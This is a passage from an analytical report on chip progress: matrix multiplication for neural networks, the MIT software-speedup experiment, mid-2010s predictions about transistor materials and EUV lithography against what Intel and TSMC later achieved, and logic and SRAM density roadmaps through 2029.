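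It also suits neural networks. A network consists of layers of units called neurons, and each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Suppose a layer has three inputs and two neurons. The first neuron has weights 1, 0 and 2, and the second has −1, 4 and −2. For the inputs 2, 1 and 3, the sums are

- first neuron: 1×2 + 0×1 + 2×3 = 8
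- second neuron: −1×2 + 4×1 − 2×3 = −4

A common choice of function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layer's outputs are 8 and 0. For a second example with inputs 1, 1 and 0, the sums are 1 and 3. Writing the weights as rows and the examples as columns turns the whole calculation into one matrix multiplication:

| Weights | × | Examples | = | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 | | 2, 1 | | 8, 1 |
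| −1, 4, −2 | | 1, 1 | | −4, 3 |
| | | 3, 0 | | |

No sum depends on any other, so four processors could compute all four at once. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, working on 4,096 examples, has about 17 million independent sums and 69 billion multiplications. The chip also uses each weight 4,096 times, once per example, so it can do a lot of arithmetic for every number it fetches from memory. Training works backward through the layers to calculate how to adjust the weights, and this too is mostly matrix multiplication. The layers and training steps must still run in order, because each layer uses the previous layer's outputs and each training step uses the weights from the step before.

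AlexNet made this match between networks and GPUs widely known. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using two Nvidia GTX 580 cards built for video games. The network had about 60 million weights. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half of the neurons on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers to save time. Training took five to six days and went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up in that year's ImageNet competition.

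Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, based on a rough count of its multiplications and additions. Two cards with a peak of about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s each could have done about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in the time the training took, which implies a utilization of around 30 percent. One core of a desktop CPU of the time, with a peak of about 50 billion FLOP/s, would have needed almost four months even running constantly at its peak.

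### Speeding up a matrix multiplication 60,000-fold

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), by Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, also uses matrix multiplication as its example. The "top" is software, algorithms and hardware design, as opposed to the transistors at the "bottom". To show how much speed ordinary programming wastes, the researchers multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer and improved the program step by step.

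| Version of the program | Seconds | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 4.4 | 47 |
| Work spread over all cores | 70 | 7.8 | 366 |
| Matrices split into blocks that fit in the caches | 3.8 | 18.4 | 6,727 |
| Compiler told to use vector instructions | 1.1 | 3.5 | 23,224 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 | 2.7 | 62,806 |

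Python is slow here because it works out what each operation means every time the operation runs, while a C compiler does so once in advance. Using 18 cores made the program only 7.8 times faster, probably because the cores were waiting for memory. Keeping blocks of data in the caches then gave the largest gain, because the cores could reuse the same numbers many times. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once, much as a GPU does on a larger scale.

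The individual gains depend on how each version is written. In *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023), a course version by Schardl, who co-wrote the paper, the first C program was only 18 times as fast as Python. Reordering its loops, without changing the arithmetic, made that program 6.5 times as fast. The final version took 0.39 seconds and was 53,292 times as fast as Python. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) found that plain C was 237 times as fast as Python, and that a single call to NumPy, a library of ready-made numerical routines, was 2,992 times as fast.

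The NumPy result matters for AI because few people who need a large matrix multiplication write it in plain Python. AI developers write their programs in Python but leave the arithmetic to heavily tuned libraries, so most of the 60,000-fold gain was never available to them. Leiserson and colleagues have a better case for everyday software, where programmers save time by building on layers of general-purpose code. *Science paper*, an account from the researchers' own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, gives the example of 20 layers that are each 80 percent as efficient as custom code and together make a program almost 100 times slower.

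In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues recommend faster software, better algorithms and hardware tailored to particular tasks. Schardl said these could make programs run tens to hundreds of times faster. They expect diminishing returns and gains that are "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", as the abstract puts it, rather than a steady replacement for Moore's law.

Several of these gains, such as the one from rewriting a Python program in C, are available only once. The fastest version in the experiment reached about 40 percent of the computer's peak speed, so further tuning of the same algorithm could make it at most 2.5 times as fast on that machine. Once a program uses all of a chip's cores, further gains from parallelism require chips with more cores. Researchers can keep finding better algorithms, but not on a predictable schedule, and each one usually helps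 with only one kind of problem.

Specialized hardware has a similar limit. The move from CPUs to GPUs, and then to circuits that only multiply matrices, removed most of the overhead around each multiplication. Once arithmetic and moving data use most of a chip's energy, removing the remaining overhead can't help much. Designers can still use numbers with fewer bits or move data less, but fitting more multipliers of the same kind into the same area requires smaller transistors.

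## Materials and lithography between the 14 nm and 7 nm generations

In the mid-2010s, many engineers doubted that manufacturers could keep shrinking transistors for much longer. The most advanced chips then on sale came from Intel's 14 nm node, which used silicon channels, copper wires and 193 nm ultraviolet lithography. Researchers and executives warned that all three would reach their limits at or below 10 nm. Yet by 2020, TSMC was making chips with more than four times the transistor density of that Intel node. The warnings are therefore a good test of how well experts can predict where chip progress will stop.

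### What IBM and Intel expected

In July 2015, IBM and its partners announced the first 7 nm test chips. They made the transistor channels of silicon-germanium and printed several layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. IBM said the researchers "had to bypass conventional semiconductor manufacturing approaches". In a post published by Nanowerk (2015), Mukesh Khare, IBM's vice president for semiconductor research, saw "no clear path to extend the life of the silicon semiconductor" further. Physics Today's *Media celebrate IBM's new chip but what happens next* quotes him as calling EUV "another game changer."

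A year later, IBM Research's *Material innovation key to 7nm and beyond* described silicon channels as "not stable" beyond the 14 nm generation. IBM expected silicon-germanium to replace them in the next generation, but it was promoting its own silicon-germanium process, so it had a reason to be pessimistic about plain silicon.

Intel gave a similar warning in February 2015, when it told reporters that getting to 7 nm would take new materials (Cutress, 2015). It gave no details, so the press speculated. *Intel forges ahead to 10nm, will move away from silicon at 7nm* (2015) concluded that 10 nm would be "the end of the road for silicon" and named indium gallium arsenide as the likeliest replacement. Semiconductor Today (2015) expected the change around 2018. The analyst David Kanter expected it even sooner, forecasting that Intel would use indium gallium arsenide and germanium at 10 nm (Merritt,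 2015).

In February 2016, Intel's chief of manufacturing said the company would have to abandon silicon transistors in about four years, according to MIT Technology Review. He admitted that Intel had not chosen a replacement. The main candidates were spintronics, which uses the magnetic orientation of electrons, and transistors that switch by tunneling.

Engineers disagreed more about lithography. IBM had built its test chip with EUV light, but Cutress reported that Intel hoped to avoid EUV until it was necessary, because the technology was developing more slowly than planned.

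### Leakage under a short gate

A shorter gate puts the drain closer to the source. The voltage on the drain then lowers the energy barrier between them, even when the transistor is off. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the silicon, and its control weakens with depth. Current leaks through the deeper silicon, and more leaks as the gate gets shorter.

The channel in a FinFET is an upright fin, and no part of it is farther from the gate than half the fin's width. This removes the path deep in the silicon where current could leak beyond the gate's control. Intel introduced fins with its 22 nm node in 2011, and TSMC followed at 16 nm in 2015.

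WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* reports that the shortest gates in Intel's 10 nm transistors were 18 nm long, and that changing the gate voltage by 70 millivolts changed the leakage tenfold. The theoretical minimum at room temperature is about 60 millivolts. Each extra volt on the drain lowered the threshold voltage by about 70 millivolts. With a hypothetical supply of 0.7 volts, the drain would therefore lower the threshold by 49 millivolts and multiply leakage by 10^(49/70), or about five, which designers can tolerate.

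Fins made silicon usable at these gate lengths, but other materials could carry more current at the same voltage. Electrons carry the current in n-type transistors, while holes, the gaps left by missing electrons, carry it in p-type transistors. Holes move more slowly than electrons through silicon. Electrons move much faster through indium gallium arsenide than through silicon, and holes move faster through germanium. Paolo Gargini, Intel's director of technology strategy, once described compounds like indium gallium arsenide as an option for 2015. He said they could give three times the performance at the same power, or the same performance at a tenth of the power, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Intel votes on III-V-on-silicon as the future chip*.

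These crystals are hard to grow on a silicon wafer. Atoms sit about 4 percent farther apart in germanium than in silicon, and about 8 percent farther apart in the usual form of indium gallium arsenide. When a thick layer of either material grows on silicon, rows of atoms fail to line up and the crystal develops defects. Mixing silicon with the germanium improves the fit. The mixture's atoms squeeze together to match the silicon below, and this strain helps holes move. IBM Research's two main challenges with silicon-germanium were avoiding defects and keeping the strain, which the crystal can lose when the manufacturer heats it or cuts it into short fins.

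TSMC built indium gallium arsenide fins on full-size silicon wafers and reported good uniformity across the wafer, according to the VLSI Symposium's *VLSI 2016 Tipsheet* (2016).

### Copper and cobalt wires

In the VLSI Symposium's *VLSI2015 Technical Tip Sheet* (2015), IBM and GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, named the rising resistance of copper wires as one of the main challenges for 7 nm. Part of the increase comes from the lining around each wire.

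Copper atoms drift into the surrounding insulator, so manufacturers line each trench with a barrier and a layer that helps the copper stick. These layers conduct poorly, and manufacturers have trouble making them thinner than a few nanometers. If the layers together are 3 nm thick on each side, copper fills 34 nm of a 40 nm wide trench (85 percent) but only 12 nm of an 18 nm wide trench (67 percent).

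Electrons travel about 40 nm between collisions in bulk copper, so in narrow wires they also scatter off the walls. They gradually push copper atoms along the wire too, a process called electromigration, until a gap opens and the connection fails.

At 10 nm, Intel made the two lowest layers of wiring from cobalt instead of copper. Cobalt has 3.7 times the resistance of copper in bulk, but its electrons travel only about 8 to 12 nm between collisions, so the walls of a narrow wire affect them less. A single film as thin as 1 nm can also replace the barrier and lining that copper needs. According to WikiChip Fuse, Intel claimed that cobalt halved the resistance of the vertical connections in these layers and made the layers five to ten times better at withstanding electromigration. Intel kept copper for the wider wires above.

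Cobalt's thinner lining leaves 16 nm of the 18 nm trench for metal, compared with 12 nm for copper. That extra third is far too little to offset cobalt's resistivity, which is 3.7 times copper's, so cobalt could conduct better along a wire only if its electrons scattered less. Intel reported gains in the vertical connections and in durability, so cobalt may not have lowered the resistance of the wires themselves.

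TSMC stayed with copper at 5 nm, although WikiChip Fuse had expected other manufacturers to adopt cobalt too. In *TSMC Details 5 nm*, WikiChip Fuse estimated that the closest wires were about 30 nm apart, compared with 36 nm at Intel's 10 nm. TSMC used thinner linings and heated the copper so that it flowed into the trenches. TSMC said these changes kept signal delay in the wires about the same as at 7 nm, after an increase between 16 nm and 7 nm.

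### Printing lines 34 nm apart with 193 nm light

Light spreads out as it passes through the fine pattern of a mask, and a lens has to collect enough of the spread light to rebuild the image. The closest lines that it can print in one exposure are

smallest distance from one line to the next = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles. The best machines for 193 nm light reach 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer, so the closest lines they can print in a single exposure are about 71 nm apart. Intel's 10 nm node required fins 34 nm apart.

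Engineers get past this limit by patterning the same layer several times. To make fins 34 nm apart, they can proceed as follows:

- They print temporary lines 136 nm apart, which is easy with 193 nm light.
- They cover everything with a thin film and etch it away from the flat surfaces, so that film remains only on the two sides of each line.
- They remove the original lines. Each has left two thin walls, and the walls are 68 nm apart.
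- They repeat the process with the walls as the new lines, which gives walls 34 nm apart.
- They etch the silicon between these walls to form the fins.

The second doubling takes three more etching steps and one more film but no extra exposure. Intel doubled twice for the fins and two layers of wiring, and once for the gates and the next four wiring layers.

This method produces long parallel stripes, which engineers must cut into separate pieces with further exposures. Each exposure must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometers. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites an estimate by ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, that a 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV. If each step ruined a hypothetical 1 percent of the chips, 71 percent would survive 34 steps and 91 percent would survive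 nine.

### How extreme ultraviolet light came 13 years late

The first EUV production machines used a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a numerical aperture of 0.33, so they could not print lines closer than about 20 nm apart in one exposure. According to *Making EUV*, ASML's own history (Hofman, 2022), Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT projected the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s and presented them to a skeptical audience in 1986.

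Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The light source was even harder to build. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, twice each, and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Exposing 125 wafers an hour required a 250-watt source. For years the source produced only a few watts, and in 2013 the source maker Cymer reported just over 10, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. If wafer output is proportional to power, a 10-watt source can expose five wafers an hour, far too few for a factory.

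VerWey writes that the industry's roadmap in the mid-1990s called for a new lithography method by 2005 to keep up with Moore's law. In 2005 there was none, and a conference speaker predicted that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Moore's law continued because engineers had found ways to extend the use of the older light. This also made EUV less urgent, which probably contributed to its delay.

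The first product with EUV-printed chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV program in 1997, said he had once expected volume production in 2006 and that EUV was therefore 13 years late.

### Intel's 10 nm delay

From 1999 to 2011, Intel began producing a new node every two years, but the 14 nm node took three. Intel blamed extra testing, more complicated masks and the time needed to raise yields. In February 2015 it said that it had learned from this and that its 10 nm pilot lines were running 50 percent faster than the 14 nm lines had, Cutress reported.

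The schedule then slipped three times. The original date in the table comes from *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018).

| Date of the plan | Expected volume production at 10 nm |
|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Second half of 2016 |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 |
| Early 2018 | Second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |

In Intel's *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015), chief executive Brian Krzanich explained the first delay, saying that new nodes were now taking about two and a half years instead of two. He said each node needed more patterning steps because the industry had gone longer than ever without a new kind of lithography, and that changes in materials added to the difficulty. He promised millions of 10 nm chips in the second half of 2017. Intel began shipping its Cannon Lake processor in early 2018, but in small numbers, and Shilov noted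 that it refused to name the buyers.

In Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Krzanich said that the 10 nm transistors worked but too many chips had defects. Some features took four, five or six rounds of patterning because 10 nm was Intel's last node without EUV. Intel had also tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as the previous node, up from a target of 2.4 times at 14 nm. He said that Intel "bit off a little too much" and would return to 2.4 times for its next node, which would use EUV.

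He also said that competitors typically aimed for 1.5 to 2.0 and that Intel's target was "maybe 20% more aggressive". That percentage is too low, since Intel's target of 2.7 is 35 percent higher than 2.0 and 80 percent higher than 1.5.

Intel did reach the density it wanted at 10 nm. TechInsights took apart a Cannon Lake chip from a Lenovo laptop, and its *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) reports 100.8 million transistors per square millimeter in the logic circuits, 2.7 times as many as at 14 nm. The distance between gates shrank from 70 to 54 nm and the smallest distance between wires from 52 to 36 nm, which together account for a factor of (70 × 52) / (54 × 36), or about 1.9. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from tighter layouts, such as placing a gate's electrical contact directly above the transistor instead of beside it.

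Intel's first widely sold 10 nm processors, named Ice Lake, reached laptops in the second half of 2019, three years after the original date.

### TSMC's 7 nm node

TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in April 2018, the same month Intel announced its last delay. TSMC used only 193 nm light, as Shilov reported in *TSMC* (2018). By July 2020 it had made a billion working 7 nm chips for more than 100 products, according to TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020).

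Despite their names, TSMC's 7 nm node and Intel's 10 nm node were about equally dense. WikiChip Fuse estimated that TSMC's 5 nm node had 171 million transistors per square millimeter, 1.87 times the density of its 7 nm node, which implies about 92 million at 7 nm. Intel's 10 nm node had about 101 million. TSMC used the same wavelength of light as Intel and could mass-produce its chips at least a year earlier.

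TSMC moved from 16 nm to 7 nm in smaller steps, with its own 10 nm node in between. It was also cautious about EUV. In the second quarter of 2019, it started volume production of N7+, a second version of its 7 nm node that used EUV for some layers. TSMC (2019) reported that N7+ had yields similar to the original version's and 15 to 20 percent higher density. Most customers could not easily move their designs to N7+, so WikiChip Fuse considers the 5 nm node of 2020 to be TSMC's first main EUV process. Samsung, by contrast, used EUV in its first 7 nm node, which it launched in October 2018, according to bit-tech.

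At 5 nm, EUV made a large difference to TSMC. From the bars of a TSMC graph, WikiChip Fuse estimated the number of masks that each node needed:

| TSMC node | Masks |
|---|---|
| 16 nm | 60 |
| 10 nm | 78 |
| 7 nm | 87 |
| 5 nm with EUV | 81 |
| 5 nm without EUV (hypothetical) | 115 |

### Which predictions came true

The new materials arrived late or only in part. TSMC's transistors had silicon channels through the 7 nm node. When TSMC presented its 5 nm node, it announced a "high-mobility channel" that improved performance by 18 percent but would not say what the channel was made of. WikiChip Fuse believed it was silicon-germanium with about 37 percent germanium. James, a chip analyst, also thought so, because pure germanium would fit silicon too poorly. TSMC's *High Mobility Channel* later confirmed that the 5 nm node uses silicon-germanium in its p-type transistors, and describes the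 node as the first advanced logic process in production to use it.

| Prediction from 2015 or 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Silicon channels fail beyond 14 nm | They lasted through TSMC's 7 nm node, and in n-type transistors beyond it |
| Silicon-germanium replaces silicon in fins | It did at TSMC's 5 nm node, but only in p-type transistors |
| Indium gallium arsenide replaces silicon at Intel's 10 or 7 nm node | No manufacturer has used it in mass-produced processors |
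| Intel abandons silicon transistors by about 2020 | Intel still makes them |
| Copper's resistance becomes a major problem at 7 nm | Intel used cobalt in two layers, while TSMC improved its copper |
| Chipmakers need EUV for 7 nm | TSMC did without it at first and relied on it at 5 nm |

IBM's forecast looks better if one ignores the name of the node. The fins on its test chip were less than 30 nm apart, closer than the 34 nm of Intel's 10 nm node and not far from the 25 nm that WikiChip Fuse estimated for TSMC's 5 nm node. In 2015 IBM showed silicon-germanium channels and EUV together, and TSMC put the same combination into mass production five years later. IBM correctly predicted which technologies would come next, but manufacturers needed them later than it expected.

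Intel's delay was mostly the result of its own engineering choices. Chipmakers could reach about 100 million transistors per square millimeter with 193 nm light, since Intel built Cannon Lake that way and TSMC sold a billion chips at 92 million. But Intel attempted a larger jump than its competitors and introduced cobalt, contacts above the gate and fourfold patterning of its wires at the same time. It is less clear which of these choices hurt most. Krzanich blamed patterning and the density target, but he was speaking to investors, and no outsider has published Intel's defect data.

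Physical limits still made each choice riskier. Every step below the 71 nm limit for a single exposure added masks and chances for defects. Without EUV, TSMC's 5 nm node would have needed almost twice as many masks as its 16 nm node. TSMC might have managed that too, but with lower yields and higher costs.

### When a warning deserves more weight

One case cannot show how often warnings about chip progress are wrong, and the warning that leakage would end Dennard scaling was right. The warnings differed in what their limits ruled out. At room temperature, a conventional transistor of any material or shape needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage to change its leakage tenfold. The limit on 193 nm light applied only to a single exposure, and engineers could use several. The case against silicon channels was mainly that other materials would carry more current, which was a reason to prefer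 them but did not stop silicon from working.

It also matters whether a replacement is already close to production. EUV was ready in time for 5 nm because governments and companies had worked on it since the 1980s. A successful demonstration is weaker evidence that a replacement will reach production. By 2016, researchers had built working fins from both silicon-germanium and indium gallium arsenide, but only silicon-germanium made it into mass-produced processors.

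A forecast of slower and more laborious progress, rather than a halt, would have been fairly accurate. Intel's 10 nm node was three years late, and TSMC used 45 percent more masks at 7 nm than at 16 nm. That extra work adds to the cost of every wafer but isn't reflected in the number of transistors per square millimeter.

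## Transistor density today and the industry's roadmaps

Transistor density has kept rising since TSMC introduced its 7 nm node in 2018, but much more slowly than one doubling every two years. By the 2 nm node of late 2025, TSMC's logic circuits were about 2.6 times as dense as at 7 nm, which works out to one doubling every five and a half years. Its on-chip memory was only about 1.5 times as dense. Industry roadmaps project that logic density will double about every seven years, which is roughly the rate since 2020.

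### Logic density from 7 nm to 2 nm

Designers build logic circuits from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each do something simple. The cells stand in rows of equal height, and each cell is a whole number of gate pitches wide. The gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* calculates density with a formula that Mark Bohr of Intel promoted. It gives 60 percent of the weight to a small cell with four transistors in three gate pitches, and 40 percent to a large cell with 32 transistors in 19. The average is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19, or about 1.474 transistors per gate pitch, so

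logic density = 1.474 / (gate pitch × cell height)

Angstronomics measured a gate pitch of 51 nm and a cell height of 210 nm on microscope images of an Apple chip made on TSMC's 5 nm node. These dimensions give about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, well below WikiChip Fuse's estimate of 171 million. According to Angstronomics, such estimates came from multiplying the 7 nm density by the improvement TSMC claimed. TSMC based that claim on layouts of a whole processor core and could choose which layouts to compare. At the lower density, the 5 nm node is about 3.7 times as dense as Intel's 14 nm node, rather than the more than four times implied by WikiChip Fuse's estimate.

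Finished chips support the lower figure. Apple's first 5 nm phone processor has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 square millimeters, or 134 million per square millimeter. SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* calculated that this was 1.49 times its predecessor's density, short of the 1.8 times TSMC had claimed, and attributed the shortfall to memory that had barely shrunk. But Angstronomics measured only a 1.52-fold increase in the density of the logic itself, which explains most of the shortfall.

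| TSMC node | Volume production | Million transistors per mm² of logic | Gain | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | April 2018 | 91 | | |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 138 | 1.52 | 3.3 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | Late 2023 | about 215 | 1.56 | about 5.5 |
| 2 nm (N2) | Late 2025 | about 236 | 1.10 | about 15 |

The last two densities are less certain than the others. Angstronomics derived the 3 nm figure from TSMC's comparison of processor cores. The 2 nm figure comes from unnamed sources cited in TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025). TSMC claims that density increased by a factor of more than 1.15 from 3 nm to 2 nm. At that rate, density would double in ten years or somewhat less.

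TechInsights puts N2 much higher, at 313 million, and Intel's 18A node at 238 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. TrendForce's figure for 18A is 184 million, the same as Bohr's formula gives for Intel's published dimensions of 50 by 160 nm. TechInsights' estimates are about 30 percent higher for both companies, so TechInsights probably assumed a different mix of cells. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* warns that the assumed mix strongly affects these figures. Comparing 313 million at 2 nm with 91 million at 7 nm would therefore exaggerate the progress.

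AI chips often have lower densities than these, because designers can choose larger cells that switch faster. Angstronomics calculated a density of 92 million transistors per square millimeter for TSMC's high-performance 5 nm cells, close to the average density of Nvidia's H100.

### Why on-chip memory stalled at 3 nm

A processor's caches are made of SRAM (static random-access memory), which usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. The table gives the area of one cell and the number of megabits that fit on a square millimeter along with the circuits that read and write the cells.

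| TSMC node | Cell area (µm²) | Megabits per mm² | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 0.027 | 25 | |
| 5 nm | 0.021 | about 32 | about 6 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 0.021 | about 32 | no growth |
| 2 nm (N2) | 0.021 | 38 | about 8 |
| A14, planned for 2028 | not published | 48 | about 9 |

Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported that the first version of TSMC's 3 nm node had an SRAM cell of 0.0199 square micrometers, slightly smaller than the 5 nm node's, but that N3E went back to the 5 nm size. From 5 nm to 2 nm, SRAM density rose by about a fifth in five and a half years. At that rate, it would double in about 21 years.

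Reports conflict on whether TSMC's SRAM cell shrank at 2 nm. Tom's Hardware reported that it had shrunk to 0.0175 square micrometers, citing a paper that TSMC was about to present, but Jones noted that the paper gave no cell size. In *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, LaPedus reported from a later conference that the cell was still 0.021 square micrometers and that TSMC had saved space in the circuits around the cells.

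LaPedus' account is more convincing. At 7 nm, 25 million cells of 0.027 square micrometers fill about two-thirds of a square millimeter. Assuming the same share at 2 nm gives roughly the smaller cell size. With the larger cell, the share rises to 80 percent. Raising the share can't save much more space, because it can't exceed 100 percent.

The new transistors probably helped indirectly. The chip-design company Synopsys reached the same SRAM density with the previous generation of transistors, but its memory ran at less than half the speed, according to Design & Reuse.

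TSMC plans a larger gain at A14, its next full node after N2. *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (IT之家, 2026) reported from a TSMC event in Munich that A14 will have 48 megabits per square millimeter, 1.28 times as many as the current version of N2. That would be the largest improvement since 5 nm, and slightly larger than the planned gain for logic.

SRAM shrinks more slowly than logic, so over several nodes it takes up a growing share of a chip's area. If a designer moved a hypothetical 7 nm chip that is half logic and half SRAM to 2 nm without changing anything else, the chip would shrink to 52 percent of its old area, and SRAM would take up 63 percent of the new area.

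### Shorter cells

Most of the recent gain in logic density came from shorter cells. Angstronomics gives a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm for TSMC's densest 7 nm cells. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) gives a gate pitch of 48 nm and a cell height of about 132 nm for a typical 2 nm node. The gate pitch fell by 16 percent and the cell height by 45 percent.

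Engineers shrink cells partly by changing their layout, an approach called design-technology co-optimization. Using fewer fins per transistor makes cells shorter. TSMC's densest 5 nm cells have two fins per transistor, while at 3 nm, rows with two fins can alternate with rows that have one. Using fewer dummy gates makes cells narrower. Neighboring cells needed two dummy gates between them at 7 nm to keep their transistors apart, but only one at 5 nm, so a small cell that had taken up four gate pitches took up three.

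These methods don't help SRAM, according to Angstronomics, which explains why only logic became denser at 3 nm. They also have drawbacks. A transistor with one fin carries less current than one with two. The lowest wires must still reach every gate, source and drain, and if they get too thin, their resistance slows the circuit.

### Gates around stacked sheets

In a gate-all-around transistor, also called a nanosheet transistor, a stack of thin horizontal sheets replaces the upright fin of a FinFET. The gate surrounds each sheet completely, which reduces leakage further. Designers can also make the sheets wider for more current or narrower to save power, whereas with fins they could only add or remove a whole fin. Samsung introduced these transistors at 3 nm, and TSMC followed with N2 and Intel with 18A.

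Nanosheets help most at low voltage. At 0.5 to 0.6 volts, TSMC's nanosheets allow clock speeds about 20 percent higher than fins do, and at 0.5 volts they reduce standby power by about 75 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node*. This matters for AI chips, whose designers can save a lot of switching power by spreading work over many slower circuits that run at low voltage. Nanosheets did less for density, as Angstronomics predicted when it called N2 a conservative first attempt that aimed for speed and power savings.

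### Power wiring on the back

In most chips, power reaches the transistors from the front, through 15 or more layers of wiring. The power wires take up space that signal wires could use, and some energy turns to heat on the way. To supply power from the back, manufacturers bond the front of the finished wafer to another wafer, grind away most of the silicon underneath and build power wires on the exposed side. Cells can then be shorter even if the remaining wires are no closer together.

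Intel was the first to put back-side power wiring into production, with 18A. Its wiring connects to the transistors' contacts, while TSMC's connects directly to the source and drain, which is harder to make but can save more space. TSMC will introduce its version with the A16 node, essentially an improved 2 nm process with power wiring on the back. TSMC claims that A16 makes circuits 1.07 to 1.10 times as dense.

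Backside power takes extra design work and mainly helps large chips that use a lot of power. IT之家 reported that only AI customers want A16 so far. Nvidia will reportedly be the first customer, while Apple is rumored to be skipping it.

### One transistor on top of another

Logic circuits need both n-type and p-type transistors, which now lie side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), one type sits on top of the other. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* estimates that this could reduce cell height from six tracks at the 2 nm node to three, where a track is the space for one wire. Engineers can make both transistors in a single stack, or build them one after the other with separate masks. The second method has simpler steps but requires very precise alignment after the wafer is flipped.

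In 2026 imec demonstrated a better way to connect the lower transistor from the back of the wafer. The lower transistor carried five times as much current, and the share of lower transistors that worked rose from 45 to 85 percent. That is good progress for a laboratory, but far from what a product needs. At that rate, if failures are independent, only about 20 percent of circuits with ten such transistors would work.

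TSMC (2024) presented an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, made from stacked transistors at a gate pitch of 48 nm. TSMC has since built a test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). Commercial AI chips have tens of billions of transistors.

### What TSMC and Intel have scheduled

TSMC's N2 node has been in volume production since the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. Apple announced a 2 nm phone processor in September 2026. The table lists TSMC's claims for N2 and later nodes. N2P is an improved version of N2, and N2U is a later improved version.

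| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | 3 nm | 15% higher | 30% lower | over 1.15 times |
| A16 | Around the end of 2026 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 1.07–1.10 times |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 1.02–1.03 times |
| A14 | Second half of 2028 | N2 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | over 1.2 times |
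| A13 | 2029 | A14 | not given | not given | about 1.06 times |

In each row, a designer can have the extra speed or the power saving, but not both in full. The figures for N2 come from TSMC's *Logic*, those for A14 from TSMC's 2025 announcement, and those for N2U and A13 from TSMC (2026). TSMC also plans A12 for 2029, a version of A14 with power wiring on the back of the chip.

A14 seems to be on schedule. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* reported that by the summer of 2026, test chips had reached nearly 90 percent of the intended transistor performance, and the yield of a test memory was also close to 90 percent. In November, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reported that customers could get a nearly final design kit. It gives a speed gain of 14 percent or a power saving of 23 percent over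 N2P. The power saving is smaller than in the table because N2P already uses less power than N2.

TSMC says its A14 process will have 1.23 times the logic density of N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025). A14 comes about three years after N2, so at that rate logic density would take about ten years to double.

Intel claims larger density gains per node, but from a lower starting point. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, 18A is 1.3 times as dense as Intel 3, and the planned 14A node will be 1.3 times as dense as 18A. Intel also expects 14A to give 15 to 20 percent more performance per watt, or to use 25 to 35 percent less power. By Bohr's formula, 14A would have about 240 million transistors per square millimeter, similar to N2 but less than the roughly 290 million that TSMC's claims imply for A14.

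Some of the claims are hard to check. Jones found that a graph in TSMC's N2 presentation showed a 55 percent improvement in power efficiency over 3 nm, although the company had announced only 30 percent. TSMC left the graph out of the final paper. Part of the gap may come from how efficiency is defined, because a chip that uses 30 percent less power for the same work does 43 percent more work per watt.

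### imec's roadmap to 2038

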